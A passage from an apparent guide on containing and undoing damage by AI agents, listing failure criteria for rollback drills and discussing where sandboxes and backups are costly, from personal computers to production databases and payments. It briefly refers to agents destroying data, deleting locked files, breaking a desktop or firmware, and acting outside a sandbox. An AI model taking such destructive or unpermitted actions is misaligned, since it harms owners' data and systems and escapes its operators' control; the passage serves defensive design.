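- The new sandbox started but failed tests that had passed before the damage.
- The agent repeated an action outside the sandbox that it had already taken.
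- A request to delete a locked file succeeded, by any route that the agent or the developer normally uses.
- Anything outside the copy changed.
- A person had to improvise a step that wasn't in the written instructions.

The last of these is worth requiring, even if it seems strict, because at PocketOS the data existed but there was no known way to recover it. One successful drill per class is weak evidence, so it makes sense to automate the drill and repeat it whenever the image, the harness or a provider's rules change.

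### Where the design is too costly or impossible

#### Personal computers

A personal computer mixes all three kinds of state. Its owner may have no list of the installed programs, and often wants the agent to work on irreplaceable files, such as Davidov's family photos. The agent could sort copies of the photos in a disposable sandbox, then ask the owner to approve the result. This needs space for a second copy, and checking 15,000 photos is so tedious that many people would approve the result without looking.

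A versioned backup outside the computer is more realistic, if the computer can add to it but not delete from it. Even if every file is safe, the owner of a machine that won't start, like Shlegeris's desktop, might still have to spend an evening reinstalling programs.

#### Long-running services

Some programs hold a lot in memory. If a service takes 40 minutes to load its data, replacing it means a 40-minute outage. The operator can avoid this by keeping a spare running, which roughly doubles the cost of the machines. A simulation that has run for a week needs to save its progress regularly, because neither an image nor a session log contains that progress. If a program can't save its progress, the operator has to rely on snapshots of the whole machine.

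#### Physical devices

A snapshot can't restore a broken part. If an agent controls a robot arm, rolling back the software leaves the arm and anything it has knocked over where they are, and the restored program may have the wrong position for the arm. Firmware can be a problem too, as the MSI notebook showed, unless the device keeps a second copy that the agent can't write to. Better protections for hardware are mechanical or electrical limits that work whatever the software does, a simulator for testing commands, and spare parts.

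#### Production databases

Restoring the web shop's whole database to 14:07 would discard any genuine orders placed since then, and copying back only the damaged rows takes skill and time. Larger backups also take longer to restore. Reading a 2 TB backup at 500 MB per second takes 67 minutes, and rebuilding a database from a dump usually takes longer than reading the dump.

Payments are harder still. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells rollback software for agents, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are difficult to undo. In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommended letting agents plan and coordinate while a fixed script carries out critical steps such as updating a database. The script can use its own limited credentials, record each change and save the original values in an "undo file". This would suit the web shop's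 price changes, since the developer can read the script once and then trust it to do the same thing each time. It doesn't help with work that can't be scripted in advance, which is often why people use agents.
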